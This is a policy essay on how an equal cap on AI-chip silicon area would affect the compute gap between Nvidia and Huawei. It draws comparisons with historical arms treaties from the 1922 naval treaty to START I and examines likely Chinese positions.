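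| How Huawei reaches 8 petaflops | Logic area (mm²) | TPP per mm² | Feynman's lead, counting every layer | Feynman's lead, by footprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+4 and more silicon | 2,640 | 12 | 7.6× | 15× |
| N+4, more silicon and a 1.7-fold gain from design | 1,550 | 21 | 4.4× | 8.9× |
| N+4 and better design, with no extra silicon | 800 | 40 | 2.3× | 4.6× |

For the middle row, Huawei would have to achieve a 1.7-fold gain in two years. Nvidia took three years to achieve that gain without a new node, between the H100 and the B300. The bottom row would need a 3.3-fold design gain, about twice Nvidia's, which is hard to believe.

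If Nvidia also improved its designs by a factor of 1.7, the middle row would return to the values in the top row. The lead would then stay about where it is today under a treaty that counted every layer, and nearly double under one that counted footprints. But Nvidia may improve more slowly than it has in the past. Epoch AI expects most of Nvidia's 2028 output to be Rubin Ultra chips, and its central guess is that they will be only 9 percent faster than Rubin.

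Huawei may also beat its roadmap at 4-bit precision. According to the headline of *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026), one version of the 960 has twice the expected 4-bit performance. If Huawei did this by adding 4-bit multipliers, as Nvidia did in the B300, the gain would help little with most training.

### Getting more from each square millimetre

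Under a cap on holdings, both sides would retire old chips that they would otherwise run for years, to make room for denser ones. The leader would gain more because its new chips are a bigger improvement over its old ones. Replacing an H100 with the same area of Rubin chips more than quadruples its compute, while replacing a 910C with the same area of 950s adds almost no compute at 16-bit precision.

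Designers would also move work off the silicon that the treaty counts. Nvidia is developing its own base dies, the chips at the bottom of HBM stacks, to take over some of the memory control from the compute die. Nvidia says this frees 25 percent more of the compute die's area and raises memory bandwidth by 30 percent. Under a cap that left out HBM, the leader would in effect get a quarter more silicon without using more of its cap. Huawei could do the same if Chinese memory makers could supply such base dies, but those makers are two generations behind on HBM.

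More power and faster memory also raise the performance of each square millimetre. Nvidia's top chip drew 171 watts in 2007, and the B300 draws 1,100, about twice as much power per square millimetre. An area cap would encourage both sides to go further, which would mean better cooling and higher electricity bills. China has plenty of electricity, so it might accept the higher bills more easily than the United States.

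Huawei expects its largest gain in memory bandwidth. The 970 should read 14.4 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. If the 970 had 1,550 mm² of logic, it would read about 9 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, almost twice the 950DT's rate but less than Rubin's 13. To reach that bandwidth, Huawei would need much better HBM than Chinese companies make today.

Huawei could gain about as much from connecting its chips better. Large training runs get only part of their chips' peak speed because the chips wait for data from one another. Huawei says its new networking technology raises that share from 20 to 35 percent in clusters of 100,000 chips (李 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场*). This would be equivalent to having 75 percent more silicon, and it would not count toward the cap because switches and cables are not AI chips. However, this is Huawei's claim about its own product,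 and American clusters are improving as well.

### Imports under a cap

Under a cap, an American license to export chips to China would be worth more to China than it is today. Without a cap, China can make up for a weaker chip by making two. Once it had filled its allowance, it could add computing power only by replacing its chips with denser ones.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. They contain about 0.49 billion mm² of logic, a third of the 1.43 billion mm² cap. If they replaced the same area of Huawei chips, China's compute under a full cap would rise from 0.88 million H100-equivalents to about 1.18 million. Newer chips would add far more, since filling the cap with Rubins would give China nine times as much compute as filling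 it with Huawei's 2026 mix.

Export licenses would therefore give Washington something to trade, but the Chinese government would rely on permission that Washington could withdraw. Beijing has already restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies are short of compute. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these older chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then stopped shipping them.

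It is also unclear whose allowance some licensed chips would count against. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, Washington approved ten Chinese companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, most of which must stay outside mainland China. If all ten bought the maximum, they would have a million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei makes in a year. A cap on chips located in China would miss most of them, so a treaty would have to count chips by owner or user as well.

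A cap on production would discourage exports if each chip counted against the side that designed it. An H200 sold to China would use up allowance that Nvidia could spend on half a Rubin, and that half would have about 4.5 times the H200's compute. Under a tight cap, American officials would have little reason to license the sale. If the chip counted against the buyer instead, Nvidia could sell it without using any of the US allowance.

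### Could the cap help China catch up?

A Chinese official might welcome the pressure to improve density. Huawei's designs have more room for improvement than Nvidia's, and its engineers can learn from what Nvidia has shown to be possible. The cap would also eliminate most of Nvidia's sales volume. With less revenue, Nvidia might redesign its chips less often, and TSMC would have fewer large customers to pay for new processes.

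The pressure would fall mainly on the leader, though, because Huawei would have little reason to save silicon while it was short of memory. Nvidia could raise its prices when chips became scarce, replacing some of the lost revenue. TSMC would still be developing new processes for phone makers.

By the time memory stopped limiting Huawei, probably around 2028, the cap would obstruct its main strategy, which is to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei's largest systems can link up to a million processors. A million 950s would contain 0.8 billion mm² of logic, more than half of a year's allowance. SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Chinese chip maker Hua Hong at the government's direction. That would increase China's output but not the density of its chips, so it would not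 help once China had used up its allowance.

China's prospects are better after 2030. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese factories to have their own extreme-ultraviolet machines before then, but CNAS cites a Reuters report that China has already built a prototype. If the machines worked for volume production, they could eventually close the twofold gap in transistor density. Ahmad and Wagner think that without them SMIC could reach about 164 million transistors per square millimetre on a future N+5 process, still well below the 224 million that TSMC offers today, and at a much higher cost than at the leading factories.

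Tighter export controls could widen the density gap. Besi, a leading maker of hybrid bonding machines, got 45 percent of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year. Controls on those machines would slow LogicFolding, although Chinese toolmakers such as Naura have begun to offer similar machines. Washington already restricts exports of the tools that fill the vertical connections needed for three or more layers, and Huawei probably needs those layers to reach its 2031 target. If an area cap left such controls in place, the leader could affect the laggard's density as well as its own.

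## How did earlier arms treaties count weapons of unequal quality?

Negotiators of earlier arms treaties also had to choose a unit for weapons of unequal quality. They usually chose something they could count or weigh, such as warship tonnage, missile silos or tanks. They dealt with quality through unequal totals, limits on the size of each weapon, or extra ceilings. The one serious attempt at a quality formula, for cruisers in 1929, was abandoned during the negotiations.

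### Battleships by the ton

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) by displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside. The official British print, FCDO (1924), lists limits of 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, a ratio of 5:5:3 among the three largest navies.

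*On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted 1991) traces the origin of those numbers. Before the conference, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes asked the General Board, a panel of senior American naval officers, for a "yardstick" to govern naval limits. The board wanted the three navies to finish most of the ships they had begun, up to a million tons each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 for Japan. Hughes instead proposed that all three stop building, at about half those totals. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw an advantage in mutual cuts because they would make the American fleet less of a threat. Japan also won a concession unrelated to tonnage when the United States promised, in Article XIX, not to build new fortifications or naval bases west of Hawaii,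 Alaska and Panama.

Tonnage worked fairly well as a unit because a ton of one navy's battleship was worth about as much as a ton of another's. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* puts the total weight of shells each fleet could fire in one round from all its heavy guns at 135 tons for the United States, 143 for Britain and 77 for Japan. Japan had 57 percent of American firepower, close to the 60 percent of American tonnage that the treaty allowed it. By contrast, equal areas of silicon in Huawei's and Nvidia's 2026 output differ fourfold in compute.

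The treaty also limited differences in quality by capping each new capital ship at 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. Britain had no battleships under construction, so the other signatories let it build two, which removed its disadvantage in quality, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018).

Measuring fleets by tonnage still caused disputes. Braisted reports that in 1927 the British revealed that they had measured their ships in "legend" tons rather than the treaty's standard tons. In standard tons their capital ships totaled about 604,000, so the real ratio was closer to 6:5:3. A silicon treaty would face a similar dispute over whether to count every layer of a stacked chip. The British and Americans also quarreled over an American plan to raise the elevation of some ships' guns, which increased their range without adding to the counted tonnage.

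### The cruiser yardstick

The 1922 treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have. The United States had few overseas bases and wanted large, long-range cruisers with 8-inch guns. Britain had bases around the world and long trade routes to patrol, so it wanted many smaller ships with 6-inch guns.

At a conference in Geneva in 1927, the Americans proposed a single cruiser total of 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for the American and British navies. The British wanted 70 to 75 cruisers, about 600,000 tons in all, and a separate, strict limit on ships with 8-inch guns. Each side proposed a way of counting that favored the ships it preferred, and the conference failed.

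In February 1929 Admiral Hilary Jones, the American navy's main authority on arms limits, suggested a formula for converting light cruisers into equivalents of the 10,000-ton type with 8-inch guns. Ambassador Hugh Gibson announced the idea that April at the League of Nations' disarmament commission in Geneva. According to the United Press Association's *Naval Tonnage*, he still called tonnage by category the simplest and fairest method. The commission adjourned without debating the formula, and Time magazine reported that neither Britain nor Japan had asked to see it.

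The formula became the basis for direct talks between Washington and London. In a telegram of 11 July, the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)* (1929), Secretary of State Henry Stimson proposed comparing ships by displacement, guns and age. He left out armor and speed, saying that they depended on the other factors, and did not expect any yardstick to be a "mathematical nicety". A second telegram with the same title proposed the 10,000-ton cruiser as the standard, with discounts for age and smaller guns. Experts would then only have to settle the size of the discounts.

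That proved difficult even within the American navy. Jones valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun, because the smaller gun fired faster and was just as effective at normal battle ranges. He thought a cruiser kept 60 percent of its value at the end of its 20-year life, while the General Board said 50 percent. If the factors multiply, a 7,000-ton light cruiser at the end of its life would count as:

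- Jones: 7,000 × 0.96 × 0.60 ≈ 4,030 tons
- General Board's age value: 7,000 × 0.96 × 0.50 = 3,360 tons

The board objected that the result depended on whatever values the experts chose, and it preferred plain tonnage. During the summer of 1929 the Americans kept their values secret from the British, so only one of the two governments could calculate the formula they were bargaining over. According to Stimson's later recollection, Jones once called the yardstick camouflage.

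### What the London treaty did with quality

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 splits cruisers into two groups by gun size and gives each navy a tonnage limit for each group. It contains no yardstick for comparing ships of unequal quality. The figures below come from the treaty text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, except for the cruiser totals, which are added here.

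| Tons allowed at the end of 1936 | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns over 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| All cruisers | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

Britain got more cruiser tonnage, and the United States got more of the strongest cruisers, those with 8-inch guns. The Spectator had described this trade during the 1929 talks. The two sides did not have to agree on how much an 8-inch cruiser was worth.

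One clause does contain a conversion rate. Article 18 let the United States give up any of its last three 8-inch heavy cruisers, of 10,000 tons each, and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers for each. That makes a ton of heavy cruiser worth about 1.5 tons of light cruiser, whereas Jones's value for the guns would have given 1.04. Giving up all three would have left the United States with 150,000 tons of heavy cruisers and 143,500 tons of light ones, 45,500 tons short of Britain's total of 339,000. A third of that shortfall is about 15,166 tons. The negotiators had worked backward from equal totals, and the rate had little to do with how well the ships fought.

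The yardstick still helped two navies of similar strength, neither of which expected to fight the other soon, reach a bargain that both could describe as parity. Braisted credits it with bringing the two governments back to negotiations after the failure of 1927. Jones told the delegation in London that he had meant it only for particular building programs at a particular time.

### Japan's objection to the ratio

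Japan got better terms in 1930 than in 1922, with 65 percent of the American cruiser tonnage, 70 percent of the destroyers and an equal submarine force. But in December 1934 its government gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. In a statement carried in the United Press Association's *Full Security*, the Japanese Foreign Office said that the inferior ratio damaged national prestige and would cause permanent discontent among the public. It also argued that new warships and aircraft had made the old ratio unsafe. It wanted a "common upper limit", the same for every navy and as low as possible. Japan's ambassador in Washington said it would discard half its fleet to get one.

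The American delegation rejected this in January 1936. In *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, Norman Davis argued that distances, coastlines, fortifications and overseas possessions determined how much navy a country needed, and concluded that "equal armaments do not insure equal security." Japan could concentrate its fleet near home, so an equal fleet would make it stronger there. Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, later told the Senate that Japan had wanted to change the 5-5-3 ratio to 3-3-3 or 5-5-5.

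The Japanese delegation left the talks, and Italy did not sign the treaty that the United States, Britain and France signed in March 1936. That treaty dropped limits on total tonnage but kept limits on individual ships, including 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns for battleships, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand.

In 1936 the leading power argued against equal numbers because they would have helped the challenger, but an equal cap on silicon area would give the leader more compute. A Chinese negotiator could therefore make Davis's argument almost word for word, that equal silicon does not ensure equal security.

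### Unequal launchers in SALT I

The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) was the first to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear missiles. It counted launchers, meaning silos on land and tubes in submarines. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States could keep its 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union its 1,618. The submarine ceilings were 710 tubes for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, but each side could reach its ceiling only by dismantling older launchers. Counting silos and the submarine tubes each side started with, the United States had 1,710 launchers and the Soviet Union had 2,358, or 38 percent more.

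The Nixon administration accepted the smaller number because many American missiles could carry several warheads aimed at separate targets, a technology known as MIRV, and because the agreement left out heavy bombers, in which the United States was well ahead. The Soviet missiles were larger and had more throw-weight, the weight of warheads and guidance equipment a missile can carry to its target. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* put the Soviet throw-weight lead at up to 120 percent and said the United States had almost twice as many warheads. It quoted the Harvard professor Paul Doty's observation that American hawks cited throw-weight while doves cited warheads.

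Officials also compared the deal with an unlimited race. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), written to defend the agreement, point out that the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had more than 1,000 submarine missiles within five years. An account of the debate reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) notes that officials who made this argument deliberately ignored how many missiles each side had when the talks began. Whether an equal-area cap favors the leader also depends on whether it is compared with an unlimited race or with what each side has when talks begin.

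Launchers were easy to see from satellites. The Interim Agreement relies on "national technical means", meaning satellites and other remote sensing, and forbids each side to interfere with them (National Academies, *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America*). The United States had wanted to ban missiles on mobile launchers because they were hard to verify, but it withdrew the proposal and declared only that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's aims (Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

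Satellite images could not show how good a missile was, so American and Soviet negotiators tried to limit quality by limiting size. They agreed not to enlarge silos by more than 10 to 15 percent and not to convert silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones. But the Soviet delegation would not accept a definition of a heavy missile, so the Americans had to state their own.

Moscow argued that British and French submarines should count on the American side, bringing the total to 50 submarines and 800 tubes, and that American submarine bases abroad gave the United States a further advantage. The Americans rejected both points. A chip treaty would raise a similar question about computing power that American companies or allies hold in other countries.

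### The Jackson amendment and SALT II

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted the talks, attacked the unequal numbers. His amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not leave the United States with lower limits on intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The Senate passed it 56 to 35 in September 1972 (Michael Krepon, *The Jackson Amendment*, Arms Control Wonk, 2009). The administration supported Jackson's goal of equal launcher numbers, according to a newspaper article in the Congressional Record (1972).

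Krepon shows that Jackson used several versions of equality in the debate. Sometimes he asked for equal numbers of missiles, and at other times for equal numbers of launchers, adjusted for throw-weight. The first was easy to explain to the public, but the second would have required the negotiators to solve the quality problem they had just avoided.

In 1974 Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok on a simple equal limit of 2,400 missiles and heavy bombers for each side, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The preamble of the 1979 SALT II treaty, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, refers to "the principle of equality and equal security". The treaty also limited missiles with multiple warheads, but it set no ceiling on either side's total throw-weight, and the Soviet Union kept 308 launchers for its heaviest missiles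 while the United States had none. Negotiators spent years on borderline cases, especially cruise missiles, where the Americans led, and the Soviet Backfire bomber, which Moscow did not want to count as strategic.

Edward Rowny, who represented the American military chiefs at the talks, resigned over the result. He explained that the Americans had at first worried little about Soviet warhead numbers because American missiles were more accurate. By the late 1970s, in his account, the Soviets had caught up in accuracy and also had three times as many warheads on land-based missiles and 3.5 times the throw-weight. They had used some of that lifting power to carry better guidance equipment, so their advantage in size had helped to shrink the American lead in quality within a decade.

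This made SALT II easy to criticize. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979), a television program that presented both sides, opponents called it a treaty "which only appears to be equal", while supporters praised it for ending the Soviet Union's numerical lead. The Senate never voted on the treaty, but both governments broadly kept to its limits until the Reagan administration repudiated them in 1986.

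### Several limits at once in START I

The Reagan administration wanted its own treaty, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), to limit warheads and throw-weight as well as missiles. The Congressional Research Service (1982) worked out what each proposed limit would cost the two sides:

| Proposed equal limit | American cuts | Soviet cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 850 missiles | 746 | 1,498 |
| 5,000 missile warheads | 2,452 | 2,400 |
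| 2,500 warheads on land-based missiles | 0 | 3,000 |
| 2,500 warheads on submarine missiles | 2,452 | 0 |
| 4 million pounds of throw-weight | 0 | 7 million pounds |

Every limit is the same for both sides, but the required cuts range from nearly equal to entirely one-sided. The choice of unit determined which side had to disarm, just as choosing between equal area and equal compute determines how much silicon the leader gives up.

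The treaty that George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in July 1991 limited launchers, warheads and throw-weight together. Each side could deploy 1,600 missiles and heavy bombers, carrying 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. No more than 4,900 of those warheads could be on ballistic missiles, and no more than 1,540 on heavy land-based missiles. Total throw-weight could not exceed 3,600 metric tons. According to data the two governments exchanged in 1990, Soviet missiles had about 6,600 tons of throw-weight and American missiles about 2,400, so the limit required the Soviet Union to cut its total by almost half while allowing the United States to increase its own.

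American concessions elsewhere were smaller than they appear from the equal totals. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it carried. Soviet bombers were discounted too, but the United States had many more bombers and so benefited more. The treaty reached formal equality by counting each side's strengths for less in some places and more in others.

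START I's complex rules depended on each side having access to the other's sites and data. The treaty provided for a dozen kinds of on-site inspection, exchanges of data from missile flight tests, and permanent monitors at the gates of certain missile factories, including the Soviet plant at Votkinsk. Flight data let each side check throw-weight, which satellites could not measure. START I took effect in December 1994 and ran for its full fifteen years. Its replacement, New START, kept the limits on launchers and warheads but dropped the one on throw-weight.

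### Equal tanks for unequal alliances

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in November 1990, set the same limits for NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact between the Atlantic and the Urals: 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 other armored combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters.

Before the treaty, NATO and the Warsaw Pact could not agree on how many tanks each had. In 1988 NATO published figures of 16,424 for itself and 51,500 for the Pact. A few months later the Pact counted 30,690 for NATO and 59,470 for itself. Much of the gap came from differing definitions, such as whether to include tanks in storage. The treaty defined a battle tank as a vehicle that weighed at least 16.5 metric tons unladen and had a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could turn full circle.

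Under that test, a Soviet T-55 designed in the 1950s used as much of the allowance as an American M1A1, which had thermal sights and far better armor. The Warsaw Pact had more old tanks, so equal totals favored NATO in quality and also required much larger cuts from the Pact. The American army already weighted weapons by effectiveness when comparing divisions, but the treaty used no such weights. The Pact pressed instead to include aircraft, where it considered NATO stronger.

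Both alliances therefore had a reason to keep their best equipment. Richer NATO members passed surplus modern tanks to allies such as Greece and Turkey, which scrapped older ones. NATO called this "cascading". Chip holders under an area cap would have the same incentive to discard their weakest silicon first.

Before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union had also moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty did not count them. By 1995 the parties had destroyed about 50,000 weapons. The Warsaw Pact dissolved before the treaty took effect in 1992, and several of its members later joined NATO, so a balance between two blocs no longer made sense. Russia's main complaints were about NATO's expansion and special limits on its own forces in the north and south. Russia stopped observing the treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

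### Inspection, and how long the limits lasted

SALT I is the clearest case of governments choosing a simple unit because each could check the other's count. The Washington and London naval treaties fit this explanation less well, and they had no inspectors. Article 10 of the London treaty required governments to report each new ship's length, beam, draft, displacement and largest gun. A rival could roughly check the tonnage against the other dimensions, but it had to trust the declaration. Governments chose tonnage mainly because admirals already used it. In START I, the two governments accepted units that were harder to check once inspectors could enter bases and factory gates.

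Die area is closer to throw-weight than to silos because satellites cannot see it. Inspectors would need factory records, or would have to X-ray or open finished chips, and with that much access they could also identify the chip's model and look up its performance. Area would still be harder to dispute than performance, but this advantage would be smaller than the one silos had over warheads in 1972.

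The record on durability is short:

| Treaty | Totals | Years in operation | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Openly unequal | 1923–1936 | Japan gave notice |
| London, 1930 | Unequal, by category | 1930–1936 | Cruiser limits expired |
| SALT I, 1972 | Openly unequal | 1972–1977 | Expired, though both sides kept to it |
| SALT II, 1979 | Equal | Observed until 1986 | United States repudiated it |
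| START I, 1991 | Equal, in several units | 1994–2009 | Expired |
| Conventional forces, 1990 | Equal | 1992–2007 | Russia suspended it |

Agreements with equal totals lasted about 12 years on average, and those with unequal totals lasted about eight. The two most criticized unequal agreements, Washington and SALT I, were criticized by the side with the lower limit. This is weak evidence for equal totals, because the two longest-lasting treaties came at the end of the Cold War, when Moscow could no longer afford an arms race. SALT II had equal totals and still failed in the Senate. Quality formulas have no track record, because the only one that governments seriously discussed was reduced to a single exchange rate in Article 18. A formula for converting SMIC's silicon into a TSMC equivalent would therefore have no successful precedent.

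### Where the comparison with chips fails

Governments were the only buyers of the weapons that earlier treaties limited, so limiting battleships saved them money, and the London treaty's preamble lists reducing the burden of armaments among its purposes. A cap at Huawei's present area would cut Nvidia's silicon by 85 percent, and the customers who lost it would be mostly private companies using AI for ordinary business. The nearest earlier parallel is merchant ships, which no naval treaty limited. Throughout the 1920s, the U.S. Navy's General Board complained that Britain had five times as many large merchant ships that could be converted into cruisers as the United States had. A cap on AI chips would have to cover chips in commercial use, because a chip that runs a customer-service program today can train a weapons model next month.

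Ships and missiles also changed more slowly than chips do. Under the London treaty, a navy could not replace a modern cruiser until it was 20 years old, and the Washington treaty stopped most battleship construction for ten years. Chip designers bring out a new generation every year or two. If performance density keeps rising by 30 to 55 percent a year, each square millimetre would provide 3.7 to 9 times as much compute by the end of even a five-year agreement like SALT I. The American advantage in missile accuracy eroded within about a decade, but the gap between Nvidia and Huawei could double or halve during a single treaty. Limits on individual weapons, such as the 35,000-ton limit on battleships, slowed such change at sea, but an area cap does not limit the performance of individual chips.

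These treaties offer no good precedent for one party controlling the supply of tools the other needs. Japan built its own battleships, and the Soviet Union built its own missiles and improved their accuracy while the talks went on. China makes its AI chips partly with machines that the United States and its allies can refuse to sell or service, so one party to a chip treaty could hold down the quality of the chips the other makes under its cap without breaking the limit. The closest precedent for a remedy is the United States' 1922 promise to leave its western Pacific islands unfortified. The promise limited an American advantage that tonnage did not measure, and Japan would not have accepted the 5:5:3 tonnage ratio without it. The equivalent for chips would be a promise about the supply of lithography machines or high-bandwidth memory.

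## Would a lagging state accept equal area as even-handed?

Beijing has taken no known public position on a silicon-area cap, so any answer has to be inferred from what Chinese officials and scholars have said about export controls, nuclear weapons and AI. Their statements suggest that China would prefer equal area to a written ratio or a limit stated in an American unit. They also suggest that China would refuse an area cap alone, because the United States could keep blocking the machines and memory that determine how much each square millimetre can do.

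### What area has in its favor

The Commerce Department wrote the TPP formula and uses it to decide which chips Chinese companies may buy. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, examines a draft American rule, since withdrawn, that would have sorted chip purchases around the world into tiers by computing power. It argues that under this rule the United States "designs the chips, sets the rules, and captures the rents". It also describes performance ceilings on exported chips as a cheap way to keep competitors in "a long-term follower position". A Chinese negotiator who accepted a limit in TPP would be adopting the unit that American officials use for those ceilings.

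The objection that TPP comes from American law is weaker than it looks. Huawei advertises its own chips in operations per second, the main component of TPP, so the two governments could write the same quantity into a treaty under another name. Area has the same link to American law, since the export rule uses it too.

A better argument for area is that a die's size is fixed once it leaves the factory, whereas chip makers can restate its performance. Nvidia's lead is larger at 4 bits than at 8, so each side would argue for the format that suited it. Nvidia also sold the H20 and the much faster H200 with the same die design, so a government that distrusts the other side's declarations would worry that a chip declared as slow could run faster.

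Inspectors can also measure a die without learning how it works. The Fudan scholars complain that the draft American rule could have made foreign buyers disclose a data center's purpose, its customers and even the architecture of the models it ran. Measuring silicon requires none of this information. The benefit is small for chips on public sale, whose speed is already known, but it would be larger for chips that a government keeps secret.

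Beijing's record on inspection is mixed. The white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) says that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and fit each country's conditions. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, warns that the document may disappoint readers who wanted more detail about China's arsenal. But the white paper also reports that China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, and calls this the most of any party. Beijing seems to object less to inspectors than to rules that single China out. A leading chip factory would still be more sensitive to inspect than most chemical plants.

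An equal number also spares the lagging state from signing a treaty that ranks it as inferior, which Japan came to resent about the 5:5:3 ratio. Chinese officials care about this kind of wording. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the state news agency's account of the November 2026 summit, quotes Xi Jinping describing a relationship "grounded in respect, fairness and reciprocity". The white paper calls for a "nondiscriminatory" treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons. A table that gave the United States four units and China one would be hard to describe in those terms.

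### Focal points and the choice of unit

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) observed in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that long negotiations over complicated formulas often "converge ultimately on something as crudely simple as equal shares". They may also converge on shares proportional to something obvious, such as population or national income, or on shares left over from an earlier, unrelated negotiation. Such outcomes are called focal points. Each side expects the other to expect them, so neither can easily hold out for a little more. If the limits were 1.43 billion mm² for one side and 1.9 billion for the other, negotiators could ask why the second limit was not 2 billion.

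*Focal points in experimental bargaining games* gives Schelling's argument that focal points matter even when the parties can talk, if the talks have a fixed deadline. Shortly before the deadline, there is a last moment when each side must make its final offer without hearing a reply. Both sides will then look for the outcome that stands out, and because they can foresee this, it shapes the earlier bargaining too. Summits between American and Chinese leaders work a little like such deadlines, though leaders can always meet again.

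Focal points are often unfair. *Anchoring for coordination*, an online essay about Schelling's book, gives the example of a country that cedes territory because the only landmark that could make a stable border is a river that favors its neighbor. Supporters of equal area could argue that it would play the same role in a chip treaty, since it is easy to see and hard to dispute, though somewhat better for the leading state.

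Negotiators settle on a river as a border when there is no other landmark, but a chip treaty could set equal caps on any of several quantities. For each one, the table shows how much more compute the leading state would have under an equal cap if both sides filled their allowances with the chips Nvidia and Huawei are making in 2026.

| Equal quantity | Leader's lead in compute |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 6.6× |
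| Logic area | 4× |
| High-bandwidth memory | 2.7× |
| Logic area per person | about none |
| Compute | none |

The first row comes from the 2026 totals. Nvidia's average chip supplies 3.9 H100-equivalents (23 million ÷ 5.9 million), and Huawei's supplies 0.59 (0.88 million ÷ 1.5 million). The memory row uses Epoch AI's estimate of compute per gigabyte.

A Chinese delegation could use the row for area per person, although its result is a coincidence. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so equal silicon per head would give it four times the allowance and cancel Nvidia's fourfold advantage in compute per unit of area. Beijing already makes this sort of comparison in the white paper, which defends China's military budget by pointing out that it is low per head and as a share of the economy.

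Schelling's argument therefore explains why a chip treaty would probably contain equal numbers, but not what those numbers would measure. Each side could propose its own kind of equality and call the other's arbitrary, much as happened in the dispute over cruisers in the 1920s. Equal compute may be the stronger focal point if governments mostly want compute. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* notes that an equal split of what the parties actually receive may be especially salient.

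### What a Chinese negotiator could say against it

An equal-area cap would write a Chinese deficit in computing power into the agreement, and both Beijing and any Chinese critic of the deal could calculate its size in advance. The gap would be much wider without an agreement. But China's leaders might regard a gap caused by American export controls as temporary and unjust, whereas they would have agreed to a gap written into a treaty.

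Equal compute would serve China better than equal area if China could build enough chips. An equal-area cap set at Huawei's present output would let Nvidia make 3.5 million H100-equivalents a year. If the treaty instead allowed each side that much compute, Huawei would need about 5.7 billion mm² of logic at its current density to reach the limit, four times what it uses now. Chinese factories might be able to make the dies, but Huawei could not get the memory. China could therefore use its full allowance under an equal-compute cap only after its memory makers caught up, while an equal-area cap would prevent it from ever using volume to make up for density.

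China would then have to compete on density, where American export controls can do most to hold it back. The white paper criticizes the "small yard with high fences" mentality of countries that keep a few key technologies from others, and it opposes "abusing the concept of national security and export control measures". It also says that the "discriminatory and exclusive rules" of certain blocs cannot replace universally accepted norms. If the export controls stayed in place, Beijing would see even an equal cap as one of those rules. This is an inference, but a fairly safe one, since the white paper objects to export controls in several chapters.

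The answer also depends on how far behind China believes it is. *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), by another group of scholars at the same Fudan University center, cites Stanford's AI Index for the claim that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March 2026, and concludes that America's structural advantages are shrinking faster than expected. Asia Times reported in July that Chinese commentators agreed that further curbs would only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. Someone who believes both claims could conclude that a fourfold deficit is tolerable, because China has nearly kept up with much less compute, but could also conclude that China doesn't need to sign an agreement at all.

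### What China's nuclear policy suggests

Beijing's nuclear policy is the nearest guide to how it treats limits on unequal forces. The United States and Russia each have several thousand nuclear warheads, while China has a few hundred and has declined American invitations to join their arms talks. In the white paper, the principle behind this is that the countries with the largest arsenals must first make "drastic and substantive reductions", and the others should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe".

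Part of this principle fits an area cap quite well. A cap at Huawei's present output would make the United States give up most of its silicon and China none. Beijing could present that as the larger power disarming first, which it has asked for in nuclear talks. A cap high enough to leave American output alone would not fit nearly as well.

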